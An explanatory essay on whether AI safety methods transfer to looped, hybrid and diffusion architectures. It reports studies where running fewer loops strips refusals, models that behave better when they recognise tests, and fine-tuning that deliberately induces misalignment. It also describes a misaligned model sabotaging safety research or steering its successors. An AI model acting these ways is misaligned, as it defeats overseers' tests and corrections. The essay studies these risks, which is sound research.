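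| Honesty training | Reward it for admitting mistakes or broken rules | Reports in plain language that trainers can check |
| Preference training | Compare pairs of answers and make the better one more likely | A way to calculate the probability of a whole answer |
| Character training | Train it on descriptions and examples of good character | Some grasp of human character, usually from human writing |

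Tests and audits need the least adaptation. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, tests models in conversations that another model invents. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made them more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. None of this requires the tested model to use attention. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers a model from Nvidia's hybrid Nemotron family alongside two transformers.

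### Fewer loops, fewer refusals

A test can run unchanged on a looped model and still mislead. A company serving such a model can often save money by running fewer loops, without changing the weights. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested Ouro models on 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests at each number of loops. Garbled answers were discarded, and another AI model judged the rest.

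| Model | Loops | Harmful requests it helped with | School mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 (full depth) | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| | 2 | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| | 1 | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 (full depth) | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| | 2 | 5.4% | 78.3% |
| | 1 | 34.4% | 51.7% |

With two loops, the smaller model kept 89 per cent of its mathematical accuracy but helped with harmful requests more than five times as often. A company that rechecked only the mathematics would miss this. The larger model barely changed at two loops, so the size of the problem varies between models.

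The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. After one loop, a probe on the smaller model's internal state separated the two almost as well as after four, scoring 0.967 against 0.986. Later loops used that information to produce a refusal.

When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary transformer, it kept 63 per cent of its mathematical ability and 89 per cent of its refusal gap, which is how much more often it refuses harmful requests than harmless ones. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, run with one loop, showed the reverse pattern, keeping 40 per cent of its mathematical ability but only 16 per cent of its refusal gap. Of three Ouro models, it was the only one for which the difference between the two losses was statistically clear.

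Ouro's developers, Zhu and colleagues, had presented the same trend as good news. They found that harmful answers became rarer with each loop, even when they ran five to eight loops instead of the four used in training. But Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, found that extra loops could make the models less safe when attackers tried to get round the safety training.

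Changing the training can reduce the problem. Ordinary safety training corrects only the answer the model gives after its last loop. After such training, another Ouro model almost never helped with harmful requests at one loop, but it refused 87 per cent of harmless ones. When Azizi and colleagues instead picked a loop at random for each training example, refusals of harmless requests fell to 59 per cent, with no loss of mathematical accuracy at full depth, though the model was still close to useless at one loop. The same method worked better on Huginn, which helped with at most 4 per cent of harmful requests at every depth from 1 to 32 loops.

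Wang, Qi and colleagues found that preference training at all four depths together worked no better than ordinary preference training. Their own method, which gives later loops small separate adjustments, cut successful attacks by more than three-quarters. The two studies used different training data and tests, so it is unclear when training across depths is enough. A developer can also avoid the problem by fixing the number of loops.

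### Safety training for diffusion models

Recurrent models and hybrids generate text from left to right, so preference training works on them as it does on transformers. Diffusion language models instead start with a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens over many steps, in an order that can vary.

A common form of preference training, direct preference optimisation, raises the score

β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))]

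where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training, and β is a constant. A transformer gets p by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. A diffusion model has no fixed order in which to do this.

In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from Ouro's, use an estimate instead. They mask random parts of an answer and measure how well the model restores them. To reduce noise in the estimates, they take eight samples and use the same masks for the old and new versions of the model. Training on 350,000 pairs of answers raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 4.7 points in school mathematics and 4.0 in following instructions. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) applies a similar estimate to a model with about 100 billion parameters, using 1.5 million pairs.

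Preference training therefore carries over once developers replace the calculation at its centre. But these projects mainly aimed to make answers more useful. Researchers who study refusals in diffusion models disagree about what safety training should target. Xie, Song and Luo found in *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) that the middle of an answer mattered more for safety than its opening, so they trained a model to refuse there. Wang, Shi and colleagues found in *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) that the opening mattered more, and that the tokens a model settles in its earliest steps strongly influence safety wherever they appear in the answer.

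Both teams studied the same 8-billion-parameter model, so their disagreement probably comes from differences in their tests. The question hardly arises for an ordinary model, because it always writes the opening of an answer first.

### Faults made for testing

Researchers often create misaligned test models by fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, models trained on material such as bad medical advice also misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Up to 40 per cent of their answers were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier recipe, and the effect appeared in every model family tested. This method needs only data and trainable weights, so researchers can try it on almost any architecture.

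Its results may not carry over so easily. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from this training after only a few good examples. Most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths of the training answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a failure to transfer between two copies of Olmo-3.1-32B, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the code copy's "misalignment direction" from the medical copy made the latter behave worse.

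If changing the training data can reverse a result, researchers can't assume it will survive a change of architecture. Honesty and character training may transfer better because they work through language, but there seem to be no public experiments testing either across architectures.

### Two routes from present research to later systems

Some alignment researchers argue that work on language models reduces risk even if the first very dangerous systems use a different design. They describe two ways it could help.

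The most direct way to carry safety research over is to repeat it on the new system. Tests and auditing software would need little change, and AI coding assistants could rerun many training experiments with little effort. Even if the old results didn't hold, researchers would already know which questions to ask and how to set up the experiments. Research on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely from a model that may be hostile, assumes little more than that the AI is a program running on a computer. People who think safety research would carry over in these ways accept that work on the chain of thought would transfer poorly.

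This argument depends mostly on developers still training the new system on large amounts of data and then fine-tuning it. A system that kept learning after its release would be harder to assess with behavioural tests, because the results would apply only to it as it was when tested.

Supporters also acknowledge that a new design may generalise differently. A test that reliably detects flattery in language models might not predict how the new system behaves elsewhere, and a fault that researchers train into it might not resemble the faults it would develop naturally. A misleading test could be worse than none if it leads a developer to release the system. The Ouro results are a mild example, because a safety score at four loops predicted little about the smaller model's safety at one loop.

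Safety research on present models could carry over indirectly if those models are used to build and oversee their successors. A trustworthy model could do safety research honestly and monitor the new system, whatever its architecture, but a misaligned one might sabotage the research or steer the new system towards its own goals.

There is some evidence that models can do part of this work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had carried out safety training against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents' best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. However, these were known failures, and the agents could measure their progress on benchmarks. A new architecture is also a harder test than a larger model, and may have faults that nobody has learned to measure.

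Critics worry most about research that looks sound to a human reviewer but stops working when the design changes. They think people need to understand what will generalise before they can judge an AI's work on that question. Others reply that developers could test an AI's judgement in other areas and then trust it with this one, much as people rely on experts whose work they can't fully check. A drawback of the indirect route is that a more helpful model can speed up work on new architectures as well as on their safety.

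### Do different models learn similar representations?

Both routes would be easier if different models represented the world in similar ways. Researchers could then translate a new model's activations into concepts they already know. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if they differ in architecture or type of training data.

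One way to test this is to give two models the same n texts, find the k texts that each model places nearest to a given one, and count how many appear on both lists. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is

k / (n − 1)

or 1 per cent with 10 neighbours and 1,001 texts. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of texts at once. For many of these, the score expected by chance rises with d/n, where d is the number of values in each model's vectors, so large models can look similar merely because their vectors are wide.

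Depth creates another bias, because researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two 24-layer models have 576 possible pairs and two 96-layer models have 9,216, so the deeper models have many more chances to match by luck.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for both biases by shuffling one model's texts and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers may itself have removed the trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

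*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge to. Some of the similarity may come from the transformer itself. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones 0.612, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity that exists before training can't reflect anything the models have learned about the world, and it might disappear if another architecture replaced the transformer.

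Shared data may explain more of it. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped related concepts, which often occur together in text, but only one reliably grouped synonyms.

The most relevant comparison, *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026), tested Mamba, which has no attention, against four transformers. All five models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. At the final layer, two transformers gave the same nearest neighbour for 39 per cent of texts on average, and Mamba and a transformer did so for 23 per cent. Chance would give 0.6 per cent. On a second set of texts, the figures were 47 and 31 per cent.

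Gabriel and colleagues then rotated all five models' activations into a shared space. Given one model's activations for a new text, they could pick out another model's activations for the same text from 32 candidates about 91 per cent of the time. But when they built the space from ordinary prose and tested it on mathematical expressions, they picked correctly from 10 candidates only 30 per cent of the time. A translator built this way might therefore fail when a model reasons in unfamiliar notation, which is when overseers would need it most.

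Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. With one loop, Ouro could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it often answered the harmful ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that models are more alike in how they represent a question than in how they turn it into an answer.

### Principles, parts and the precedent of image networks

Critics of research on current models expect much of it to become obsolete. In about ten years, the focus of AI moved from classifying images to generating them and then to language models. These critics advise researchers to look for principles simple and general enough to survive the next change, even though nobody knows what it will be.

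They point to Emmy Noether's theorem of 1918, which shows that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Noether proved it for classical physics, which quantum mechanics later replaced, but the principle still held and helped physicists find the new laws.

The opposing view is that many fields advance through small improvements that combine easily, and that a new design often keeps most of the old parts. Hybrids fit this view. A model with a residual stream can accept new types of layer, so developers could replace a transformer bit by bit, and safety researchers could adapt their tools along the way. But enough small changes can produce a design for which few of the original tools work.

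Both sides cite how circuit analysis moved from image networks to transformers. Chris Olah's team studied InceptionV1 and found neurons that detect curves and circuits that combine simpler shapes into objects. When Olah and others turned to transformers, they kept the aim and the idea of a circuit but needed new mathematics, as Elhage and colleagues reported.

The team also kept its experience and its expectation that similar circuits would appear in different networks. Some of its methods and findings were less useful. The catalogue of curve detectors was no help with language. In image networks, researchers could often learn what a neuron responded to by generating a picture that activated it strongly. This was harder with text, which consists of separate tokens, and many neurons in transformers had no single clear meaning. Researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders to find more readable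 features.

Pessimists conclude that the team had to start almost from zero. Optimists reply that it made rapid progress because its skills and principles transferred. The history can't show which side is right, because many of the same people did both kinds of work and the data changed from images to text along with the architecture. When researchers later moved from transformers to Mamba, the data was still text, and they could reuse many of their tools with modest changes. A change of architecture alone may therefore set research back less than the earlier move suggests.

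### When would a new paradigm come?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who think human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He lists past landmarks, including the multi-layer neural network in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

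On this rule, an advance as large as the transformer should come in about nine years, and one as large as deep learning in about 16. Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that they will come within three and five years. These figures match a simple formula for an advance that is T years old:

chance of no successor within t years = T / (T + t)

For the transformer, T is 9, so the chance of no successor within three years is 9/12, or 75 per cent.

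The rule assumes that the present is a typical moment in the transformer's period of dominance, which nobody can know. Its result also depends on which advances are counted. Alexander's list includes the training methods behind chatbots in 2022, and measured from then, the same formula gives a 25 per cent chance of a successor within 16 months. His list also has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected the next advance around 1985, 25 years too early. The formula gives a wait that long a chance of about 21 per cent, so a single case can hardly prove it wrong.

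Alexander thinks the next advance will probably come sooner than the rule implies, because the number of researchers has grown quickly and AI will increasingly do research too. But many of those researchers are improving the transformer, which makes it harder for a rival architecture to catch up.

He also argues that frontier developers won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalled, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying existing ideas and then continue scaling. The first claim fits the record so far, since no leading developer is known to have abandoned attention. But developers have adopted hybrids and loops while scaling still worked, because these made models cheaper or more capable. So they may be unwilling to risk a complete replacement but still change the architecture one part at a time.

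A few months also seems too short for some designs. MiniMax found its hybrid's weakness in reasoning only at larger scale, after small tests had gone well. Alexander notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that developers now have the computing power. Having that power helps a design that runs well on existing clusters, but a cellular network would need new software and perhaps new chips.

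His argument from Lindy's Law estimates when a new paradigm will be invented, while his argument about scaling concerns when developers would adopt it. If transformers keep improving, a successor could exist for years before a frontier developer used it, as has already happened with the transformer's rivals. The chance of a switch within three years would then be lower than 25 per cent.

The formula gives the transformer a 64 per cent chance of going five more years without a successor of equal importance, so a five-year safety project on transformers would face roughly a one-in-three chance that such a successor appeared before it ended. The work might not all be lost, because even an advance of that size could keep the residual stream and written reasoning.
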